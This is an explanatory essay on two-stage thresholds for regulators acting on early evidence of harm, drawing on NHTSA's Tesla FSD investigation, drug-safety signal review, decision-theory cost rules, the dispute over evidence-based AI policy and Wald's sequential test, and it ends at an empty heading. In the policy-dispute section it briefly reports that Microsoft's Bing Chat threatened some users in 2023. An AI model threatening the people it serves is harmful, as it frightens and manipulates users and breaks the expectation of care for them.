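# Acting on early evidence of AI harm: a low first threshold and stricter later review

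## False alarms, delay and the idea of two thresholds

A two-threshold scheme allows an oversight body to act on a suspected harm before anyone has proved it, provided that stronger evidence follows. The body needs only plausible evidence to take a limited, provisional measure, such as a notice, a demand for data, a restriction or a temporary suspension. It must later meet a stricter standard to keep the measure in force or make it final. Courts and drug regulators in the United States have worked with versions of this arrangement for decades, and some newer rules on AI have the same structure. All of them respond to the risk of acting too early or too late, which a current investigation of driving software illustrates.

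### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver assistance system. It drives under human supervision and detects the road with cameras alone. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation after four reports of crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars had killed a pedestrian. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), estimated that the case concerned about 2.4 million cars. Investigators wanted to know whether FSD could detect and respond to poor visibility, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had since changed in the software.

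Seventeen months later the agency had nine incidents, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed this stage on 18 March 2026. It reported that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden further crashes.

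None of this proves a defect. Nine incidents among 2.4 million cars do not give a crash rate, because the report has no figure for how far the cars drove in glare or fog, or for how often unassisted drivers crash in the same conditions. NHTSA judged the data worrying enough to begin an engineering analysis, in which its staff test the vehicles. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA needs it before seeking a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA had made no recall decision by early December 2026.

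### Two errors and a single standard of proof

NHTSA could go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a measure taken against a harm that turns out not to exist. If FSD copes with glare as well as a human driver does, a recall would burden Tesla and its customers without removing any danger. Delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a real harm and action against it. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, and NHTSA opened its investigation that October. If the defect is real, the delay before the first official step was more than ten months, counting from that death. Never acting on a real harm is the extreme case of delay.

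Suppose the agency had only one decision to make, whether to recall a car, and one standard of proof. Crash reports would come in one at a time. With a low standard, four similar reports might be enough, and the agency would sometimes recall cars over a coincidence. A high standard might require thirty. That would prevent most false alarms, but whenever the defect was real, people would keep crashing while the agency waited for more reports. For a given flow of evidence, changing the standard can reduce either false alarms or delay only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the agency would need better or faster evidence.

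Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, describe this dilemma at NHTSA. The agency is short of staff, so an investigation opened too early can waste resources or push a manufacturer into a premature recall, while waiting leaves drivers exposed. They collected the records of 577 investigations that NHTSA closed between January 2009 and May 2021. Of these, 309 led to at least one recall and 268 to none. That is a high yield for a first look at a suspicion, but it may come partly from waiting. The median time from the first complaint to the opening of an investigation was 567 days. Both figures need some care, because some of the investigations were checks on recalls already under way, and a manufacturer may recall cars without conceding a defect.

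The investigation adds its own delay. NHTSA aims to finish the first stage within 120 days and the second within a year, but it routinely misses both targets, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). The US transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found missed targets in all five types of investigation it examined. The first stage of the FSD case took 517 days.

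### The parts of a staged scheme

A staged scheme splits the single decision in two and starts with a signal, a term from drug safety. The standard definition, which *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* takes from an international working group, is information that suggests a new causal link and is "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A signal is thus a reason to check, and the number of reports behind it can mislead people about the harm. NHTSA once had reports of unexpected braking, which drivers called phantom braking, in about 25,900 Teslas. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records no crash among them, and notes that complaints rose around recalls and press coverage. The incidents with another Tesla feature, which moves a parked car by remote control, were real but did little harm. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA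 Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported about 100 crashes and no injuries when the agency closed that case.

The first threshold is the weaker of the two standards of evidence, and a signal must meet it before the body may take a provisional measure. In the FSD case, four crash reports met it, and the measure was mild. NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), within three weeks, and the cars stayed on the road. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken a similarly early step with AI developers. It is conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and others to uncover potential dangers to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Other provisional measures are more severe, up to suspending a product.

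While the measure is in force, the body gathers evidence, often from the measure itself. The body then applies the second threshold, the stricter standard that the case must meet for the measure to continue or become final. NHTSA's procedure is roughly similar, with a preliminary evaluation followed, if necessary, by an engineering analysis (DOT OIG, 2016). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also works in steps. Officials first confirm a drug-safety signal, and a committee then ranks and assesses it (*Signal management and risk minimization strategy*). The committee can close the matter, ask for more information or recommend regulatory action.

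The later review either confirms the measure or reverses it. Reversal means that the measure lapses for lack of evidence, though the harm may still be real. When NHTSA closed the phantom-braking case in June 2026, after more than four years, it said that the closure was not a finding that no defect existed.

Without a second stage, suspicions accumulate without being confirmed or ruled out. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) traced 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had published after statistical searches of report databases. They found only one later study relevant to any of them, and it found no link. They used two search services, so they may have missed other follow-up work. Still, a doctor who read the original papers would have had little way to tell real reactions from false alarms.

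### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 signals reach a regulator and 50 of them reflect a real harm. The base rate, meaning the share of suspected harms that are real before anyone weighs new evidence, is 5%. The first stage catches 90% of the real harms and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It therefore triggers provisional measures in 45 real cases and 190 of the 950 unfounded ones. Only 19% of these 235 measures address a real harm, because there are so many more unfounded signals than real ones.

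The second stage examines the 235 cases that remain. It catches 90% of the real harms and wrongly passes 5% of the others. This leaves about 40 true cases and 10 false ones (40.5 and 9.5 before rounding), so 81% of the measures now address a real harm.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the harm is real than if it is not. For a flag at the first stage, the ratio is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. For a pass at the second, it is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds that the harm is real start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 4.5 to 19, which is a probability of about 19%. Multiplying again by 18 gives odds of 81 to 19, or 81%.

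| Rule | Real harms acted on | False alarms | Share of measures that address a real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Second test alone, on all 1,000 signals | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Both tests, measures still in force at the end | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

The strict test alone would catch as many real harms as the lenient one, but it would protect nobody until the fuller evidence was in, and the regulator would have to investigate 1,000 cases in depth instead of 235. Using two stages protects people early in 45 of the 50 real cases. It also places 190 companies or products under a measure they did not deserve, and about 180 of them are released only after the second stage. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the provisional measure is compared with the harm it prevents.

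Using two stages also means missing more real harms. The first stage misses 5 and the second drops another 4.5, so nearly one real harm in five ends up with no measure against it, compared with one in ten under either test alone. The second loss is more awkward because the regulator had a measure in place against a real harm and lifted it.

The results depend heavily on the base rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 signals were real, 2% of those flagged by the first test would be real, and 29% of those still flagged after the second. If 200 were real, the figures would be 53% and 95%. Vaccine makers had some experience of a low base rate during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they compared the number of medical events after vaccination with the number expected anyway. The comparison was sensitive and covered a great many events, and some ratios of observed to expected events were high. But according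 to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, none of the ratios that prompted further assessment proved to reflect a causal link to the vaccine.

The arithmetic also assumes that the two stages err independently, so that an unfounded signal that passes the first test is no more likely than any other unfounded signal to pass the second. Often it is more likely. If a news story inflated the number of complaints and both stages rely on those complaints, the error survives. In the worst case, every signal that could pass the second test has already passed the first. The result is then 45 true and 47.5 false signals, the same as the second test would give alone, so the first stage makes the response faster but no more accurate. The second stage should therefore use a different kind of evidence, as NHTSA's does when engineers test vehicles instead of counting more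 reports.

Evidence from drug regulation gives this some support. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, studied 172 signals that the EMA's safety committee resolved between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the product information in 101 cases and closed 71 without action. It made a change in 18 of the 20 cases where three or more kinds of data supported the signal. No single kind of data predicted the outcome. Twenty cases is a small sample, and the study measured the committee's decisions, which may have been wrong.

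Real screening rates vary widely around those in the example. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes a pilot with British primary care records in which reviewers closed more than 400 of about 500 statistical signals at the first check. The example's first stage similarly dismisses 765 of 1,000. The EMA passed a smaller share in 2024, when 71 of the 1,254 potential signals it reviewed, just under 6%, went on to full assessment, according to Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS). That is the share that passed a filter, not the base rate of real harms, which nobody can observe directly. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that drug safety has no universally accepted standard for telling a true risk from a false positive, so any estimate of a regulator's error rates depends on a judgment about which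 signals were real.

### Three systems for comparison

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between error and delay since the 1940s through sequential tests, which assess evidence as it arrives and stop when it crosses a boundary. In some collective actions, lawsuits that workers or job applicants in a similar position can opt into, US federal courts allow potential members to be notified on limited evidence and examine the fuller record later. A case over Workday's hiring software has passed that first step. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients on early evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, and expects a later trial to show that patients benefit. The FDA's early step is a permission, whereas most provisional measures against AI harms would be restrictions, so a mistake would harm different people.

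### Evidence of harm and evidence of cause

People can be certain that a harm occurred but know very little about its cause. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the driver had overridden the car's driver assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). NHTSA was also investigating the crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Given the board's finding, the crash would have been a poor reason to restrict the software.

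The same gap affects crash statistics. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) drew on federal records in which the system was "engaged". This means the software was on, but doesn't show whether the software or the driver failed, or whether anyone could have avoided the crash. Drug regulators narrow the gap partly by asking for a mechanism. Among the signals that Insani and colleagues studied, the committee changed the product information in 73% of cases where assessors had discussed a plausible biological mechanism, and in 39% of the others.

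A first threshold can set different standards for evidence of harm and evidence of its cause. A demand for data requires good reason to think that people are being harmed, but only a plausible link to the company that holds the records, since the purpose of the demand is to find the cause. A restriction on one company's product requires stronger evidence of that link, because if the cause lies elsewhere, the restriction burdens the company and the harm continues.

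## How strong early evidence must be before acting

The worked example left open whether early measures are worthwhile when only 19% of them address a real harm. A short formula from decision theory answers such questions by giving the lowest probability of harm at which a measure is worth taking.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, given the evidence so far. *C* is the cost of the measure if the harm is not real, such as a company's lost sales or the useful service that its customers go without. *L* is the net loss that the measure avoids if the harm is real, meaning the damage it prevents minus what the measure itself costs. Acting brings an expected gain of *p* × *L* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is the larger of the two when

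*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 50. A notice that costs 1 is then worth sending once *p* exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A suspension that costs 20 is justified only once *p* exceeds 20/70, or about 29%. The first threshold should therefore depend on the measure, since the same evidence can be enough for a notice but too weak for a suspension.

With these figures, the regulator in the worked example should send notices in the 235 cases that its first test flagged, but should not suspend any products yet. Suspending all 235 would prevent a loss of 2,250 in the 45 real cases but cause a loss of 3,800 in the 190 unfounded ones. After the second test, the probability that a case is real is 81%, and suspension is clearly worthwhile. An unfounded notice causes so small a loss that even the 5% base rate exceeds the threshold for sending one, so sending notices in all 1,000 cases would be better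 than sending none. Sending them only in the flagged cases is better still, because only 5 of the 765 cases that the first test clears are real, and that rate of 0.7% is too low to justify a notice.

These figures assume that a notice prevents as much harm as a suspension, but a notice that leaves the product in use may prevent much less. If it avoids a loss of 5 instead of 50, its threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%. Suspending the product instead of sending a notice then adds 19 to the loss from a false alarm and 45 to the loss avoided, which is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 19/64, or about 30%. A body using these figures would do nothing below 17%, send a notice between 17% and 30%, and suspend the product above 30%.

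In everyday life, how likely something must be before people act on it depends on the consequences of acting. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, points out that a 10% chance of illness is reason enough for a flu shot and a 30% chance of rain may justify an umbrella, but nobody would cancel a trip to a best friend's wedding unless the wedding was almost certain to be called off. Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, was trying to interpret "plausible", the US Supreme Court's test for whether a lawsuit may go beyond its first stage. The Court has denied that this is a "probability requirement", yet it demands more than a "sheer possibility" of wrongdoing. Kaplow tentatively suggests that the Court had a balancing test in mind, in which the necessary probability depends on the consequences of letting the case continue. If so, "plausible evidence" does not correspond to any fixed percentage.

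Regulators rarely know *p* as a single number. If they know only that it is between 5% and 25%, the original notice is worth sending at every value in that range, but suspension is not justified at any of them. If the range is 10% to 50%, the evidence does not settle whether to suspend. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a test of this kind for institutions that rely on AI inferences about people. When the evidence supports only a range of values, a regulator should ask whether the action is justified throughout that range. Applied to protective measures, such a test favours inaction, because it does not require doing nothing to be justified throughout the range, though a regulator would have equal reason to ask that.

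The rule also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A false alarm hurts a company and its customers, while delay hurts the people the product injures. Someone who thinks a physical injury matters more than an equal sum in lost sales can give it more weight in *L*, but the formula does not determine how much.

### Harms and measures that cannot be undone

The simple rule treats the decision as final, but a body in a staged scheme decides for a limited time and then decides again. Suppose the figures of 20 and 50 describe a year-long suspension, and an investigation will establish within three months whether the harm is real. The body then has to decide only about those three months. If costs and benefits build up evenly, suspending for a quarter of the year costs 5 and avoids a loss of 12.5, so the threshold is still 29%.

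The threshold changes a great deal if either the harm or the damage from a suspension is irreversible. Suppose the harm will run its full course unless the body stops it now, as might happen when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and others copy them. The loss from waiting is then the whole 50, while the loss from a three-month suspension is still only 5, so the threshold falls to 5/55, or 9%. Now suppose instead that the harm is easy to stop later, but a three-month suspension does a full year's damage because customers leave and don't return. The loss from suspending is then 20 and the loss from waiting is 12.5, so the threshold rises to 62%.

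| | Body can still stop the harm after three months | Whole harm follows unless the body acts now |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension does three months' damage | 29% | 9% |
| Suspension does a year's damage | 62% | 29% |

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if better information may arrive later, the expected benefits of development should have to exceed its expected costs by some margin, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. This argument favors whichever step people can reverse. It doesn't always favor regulation, as is sometimes assumed, because a restriction that bankrupts a small company is also irreversible.

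*Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) showed that the prospect of learning more later calls for more caution now only under some attitudes to risk, partly because people who expect to know more later can also expect to correct their course. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, society learns about the dangers over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

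Suspending a product can also cut off evidence about its harms. NHTSA's count of FSD incidents rose from four to nine while the cars stayed on the road. A suspension would have ended the supply of new crash reports, although engineers could still have tested the vehicles. Some harms appear only in ordinary use, so after a suspension the body might know little more about them at its later review than it did at the start. Requiring data or incident reports, by contrast, produces useful information even if it prevents no harm directly, so it is worth doing at a lower probability of harm. But if a product stays in use to gather evidence and the harm is real, people will be injured in the meantime. A partial restriction, with good records of the use that continues, may be a reasonable compromise.

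### How companies respond to the threshold

The rule so far assumes that behaviour does not change in response to it. In Kaplow's theory, companies and individuals know roughly how authorities will treat them and act accordingly. The prospect that an authority will let a case continue past an early stage discourages harmful conduct, but it also discourages some harmless conduct, which Kaplow calls chilling. Continuing a case also costs money. Both effects on conduct occur even when cases end without liability, because defending a case is expensive.

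This matters for the value of *C*, because even a demand for information can have serious effects. Kaplow notes that when US antitrust agencies make a second request for information about a merger, the companies may abandon it before any court has reached even a preliminary decision. *Deterrence in Merger Review* models a process of this type and concludes that recent changes in US policy would deter bad mergers but also a greater number of good ones. This result comes from a model and compares only the numbers of mergers. It does not show that the changes do more harm than good, since the harm from one bad merger might outweigh the benefits of several good ones.

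Kaplow also questions the common belief that the standard of evidence should rise from stage to stage. The expense of a trial is a reason to demand strong evidence before holding one, but by the end the parties have already spent most of that money. It can therefore be rational to require more evidence to start a trial than to win one. A rising standard is easier to justify when the cheap and informative steps come first, as in screening, because each later step then costs more for what it reveals.

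Under the cost rule, the second threshold is higher than the first when the final measure is more burdensome than the provisional one, for instance when a three-month suspension becomes a permanent ban. If the measure, its cost and the loss it avoids stay the same, so does the required probability. A review can also demand better evidence without requiring a higher probability, for example vehicle tests where complaints were enough before.

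A lenient first threshold can be a poor match for a very strict second one. Kaplow points out that if most cases will fail later, the cost of continuing them may be largely wasted. In the worked example, 185 of the 235 measures failed at the second stage. Each needed an investigation, and the body should include that cost when it sets the first threshold. If the investigation costs *K* whatever it finds, acting is worthwhile when *p* exceeds (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *L*). For the notice that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 50, an investigation costing 2 raises the threshold from 2% to 6%.

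A high first threshold can be impossible to meet even when the claim is true. American litigants obtain documents from their opponents only after their case has survived the first stage. If surviving that stage requires incriminating information that only the defendant has, some sound cases will fail. Kaplow finds that this problem tends to favour letting cases continue where it is typical, though it can favour ending them where it is exceptional. It is likely to be common with AI systems, because developers hold the records of how people use the systems and what the systems do.

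The full theory is more complex than a target probability. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, found that the best rule for early stages differs in kind from the rule for imposing liability at the end. But Kaplow distinguishes cases about past conduct from the regulation of future conduct, such as licensing and merger approval, where ordinary decision analysis fits better. Most provisional measures on AI products concern what a company may do next, so the cost rule is a reasonable starting point for them, provided that *C* includes the value lost when companies drop projects for fear of an investigation.

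### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from advanced AI models. In his veto message, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote these statements, among others, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argue that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to obtain. Everyone in this dispute says that evidence matters, but they differ over *p*, *C* and *L*, and over which mistakes people could later undo.

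Some participants doubt that anyone can estimate *p* at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that assigning a probability to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks) is not meaningful, because there are no past data to check the predictions against. They conclude that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested at the time of the veto. They count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence alongside observed harm, and remark that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage.

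The comparison is only partly convincing. Predictions about nuclear weapons rest on well-tested physics, but no equally strong theory predicts what advanced AI will do. The California report itself says that experts who look at the same incomplete evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking or loss of control disagree widely. Some expect such harms to be decades away, and others think they could come within months. A regulator still has to decide whether to act, though, and doing nothing because the probability *p* is unknown has the same effect as deciding that *p* is below the threshold.

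The value of *L* depends on what AI is compared with. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of earlier computer systems. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, using search engines as one point of comparison. Because data on marginal risk is lacking, they propose rules that generate evidence, such as disclosure requirements, access for outside evaluators and reports of harmful events, whereas Casado would wait. The concept of marginal risk is sound, since a measure can't avoid a loss that would have happened without AI. Requiring knowledge of marginal risk before adopting any new rule is harder to defend, because some of the rules would provide that knowledge.

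The sharpest disagreement concerns *C*. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They write that a registration rule that covers too many companies results in some unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call practically negligible.

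This follows the cost rule closely, since the measure has a small *C* and therefore a low threshold. The two camps also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and 16 co-authors had argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, which is the same rule with a large *C*. Casper and colleagues object mainly that the article's four milestones, among them a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, are so vague that nobody could say when researchers had reached them, so opponents of regulation could use the unfinished research as a reason for endless delay. They also criticise five of the article's authors for ties to AI companies that it did not list. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

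The claim that process rules impose almost no burden needs more support. Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that the rules are too burdensome by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices on the list. This answers the objection better for large developers than for small ones. A second objection is that information gathered under mild rules will lead to harsher rules or to lawsuits. They reply that this would happen only if people found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from knowledge about the products it uses. That is a good reply if later decision-makers weigh the evidence well, but a company may still abandon a harmless project because it expects them to weigh it badly, which is the chilling effect in Kaplow's theory.

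Critics of precaution also stress the benefits lost when a technology is restricted. Lofgren and the other signatories worried about American competitiveness. They allowed that the risks might justify the bill's precautions but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, respond to the objection that precaution fails a cost-benefit test. They argue that when failures spread from one system to others, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burdens of early safeguards are often only additive. Closing borders in a pandemic, for example, works best before the disease has spread and may achieve little by the time the facts are clear.

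In the cost rule, *L* shrinks as the body waits. If a suspension costing 20 would avoid a loss of 50 today but only 10 in six months, its threshold rises from 29% to 67% over that time. The evidence may improve and still fall further short of the threshold. Kolt and colleagues restrict the argument to systems whose failures could spread quickly, and they leave its application in particular settings to future work. The costs of caution can also multiply if a mistaken restriction holds back a product that others would have built on.

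Both sides can appeal to irreversibility. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, and many of the underlying weaknesses remained as the network grew. It was too late to correct the design easily. Opponents of early rules can reply that regulations also become entrenched. If a suspension meant to last three months lasts a year whenever the suspicion is unfounded, its cost rises from 5 to 20 and its threshold from 29% to 62%, the same threshold as for a measure that nobody can undo. Supporters of a low first threshold therefore have particular reason to want expiry rules that work.

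Much of the dispute is about what to conclude when nobody has reported a harm. A lack of reports is good evidence of safety if someone was looking for harm and would have reported it. Casper and colleagues doubt both conditions. They note that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. They also cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent may use the documents in court. Tobacco and oil companies went further and publicly stressed uncertainty about harms that their own research had confirmed. According to the California report, ExxonMobil researchers had projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy. These histories show that an industry can hold the decisive evidence for decades, although the report's contributors say they are not attributing the same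 motives to AI companies. The histories are also a biased sample, because people retell the cases in which the harm turned out to be real.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to correct this bias by looking for the opposite cases, in which governments acted and the danger proved imaginary. The European Environment Agency had asked industry representatives for examples while preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, updated a 2007 review by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner in *Risk Analysis*.

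The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government must have taken measures to reduce the suspected risk, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later science must also have shown with "high confidence", which the researchers set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then reviews by national agencies, and journal articles if neither existed.

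| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government took regulatory action | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms differ widely. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back but did far less damage than expected. In 1977 the United States required warning labels for the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism does not appear to apply to humans. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic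 that never came.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that critics of precaution chose many of their examples of false alarms badly. Those examples included acid rain, the ozone hole and second-hand smoke. The 88 complaints in the study are not a representative sample of regulatory decisions, and most of them came from four publications. If a small company withdrew a harmless product after a warning and nobody wrote about it, the case could not appear. The study therefore cannot give regulators the base rate of false alarms that they need. Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, but they have no comparable figure for missed harms because they did not count them by the same method.

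The definition of a false alarm also keeps the number low, because it requires proof that something is harmless. Scientists find this very hard to prove, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Of the 64 cases in which the risk was real, imaginary or unsettled, 32 were unsettled. If all 32 proved to be real risks, 4 of the 64 (6%) would be false alarms. If all 32 proved harmless and governments had acted in each, the share would be 56%. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for "very high strengths of evidence" before they accept a causal link. That criticism is reasonable where delay is dangerous, but requiring equally strong evidence of safety keeps doubtful alarms out of the count of false ones.

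Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their categories involve judgment and other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also leave out official investigations and public statements, which are among the most common provisional measures. An alarm can do damage even without regulation. They class the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism as unregulated because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, yet fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. A real risk can also provoke an excessive response. A government that concludes acid rain harms some sensitive forests must still decide how much to spend on preventing it.

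The swine flu case shows why acting on a false alarm is not necessarily a bad decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the 1918 flu, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and officials stopped the programme. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million.

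The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Putting these sums into the cost rule gives a threshold between 5% and 6%, or about 10% if the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss. This rough calculation ignores inflation and the people the vaccine injured, but it suggests that a fairly small chance of a pandemic could justify the expense. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong. With thresholds this low, a regulator that follows the rule correctly will raise many false alarms, and counting them is of little use unless someone also adds up what they cost.

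A better criticism is that officials hardly discussed a more reversible measure. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues considered this during a break and rejected it, because distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. They may have been right about the timing, but a stockpile would have kept the option of vaccinating people later without exposing anyone to side effects in the meantime.

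The four cases also differ in how quickly governments noticed their mistakes. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do only short-term damage because officials can catch them quickly. Officials caught the swine flu mistake within one winter, but food irradiation took much longer. US regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harmful effects in animals, and did not approve the process for spices until 1983. Shoppers lost little, since better hygiene could achieve much of the same result. A false alarm about a product with no good substitute would have harmed them more each year it lasted.

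## What sequential tests say about when to decide

The cost rule gives the probability of harm at which a measure becomes worthwhile, but evidence usually reaches a regulator one case at a time. Sequential tests suit this situation. The statistician Abraham Wald set out the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

### Wald's test, step by step

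Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients can safely wait, and staff later check whether each decision harmed the patient. Even a sound system would harm 1% of patients, but a regulator suspects that this one is faulty and harms 3%.

Wald's test starts from these two hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability for every outcome. The regulator keeps a running likelihood ratio, which begins at 1. A harmful case is three times as probable if the system is faulty as if it is sound, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A harmless case has a probability of 97% if the system is faulty and 99% if it is sound, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. About 54 harmless cases cancel one harmful case.

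Before the first case arrives, the regulator chooses two error rates. The chance of a false alarm about a sound system is α, and the chance of clearing a faulty one is β. These determine two boundaries:

upper boundary ≈ (1 − β) / α

lower boundary ≈ β / (1 − α)

The regulator concludes that the system is faulty if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, and clears the system if the ratio falls to the lower one. Otherwise, the regulator waits for another case. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the boundaries are 90 and about 0.1.

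*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, derives the upper boundary with a short argument. Every sequence of outcomes that raises the ratio to some boundary *B* is at least *B* times more probable if the system is faulty than if it is sound. A faulty system produces one of these sequences with probability 1 − β, so a sound system does so with probability at most (1 − β)/*B*. Setting *B* at (1 − β)/α keeps this probability at or below α. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

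The formulas are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, which statisticians call overshoot. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, recommend slightly wider boundaries of 1/α and β, which guarantee that both error rates stay within their limits. In the triage example these boundaries are 100 and 0.1. The ratio falls to 0.1 if none of the first 113 patients is harmed, which would happen about 3% of the time with a faulty system.

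### Two thresholds on one ratio

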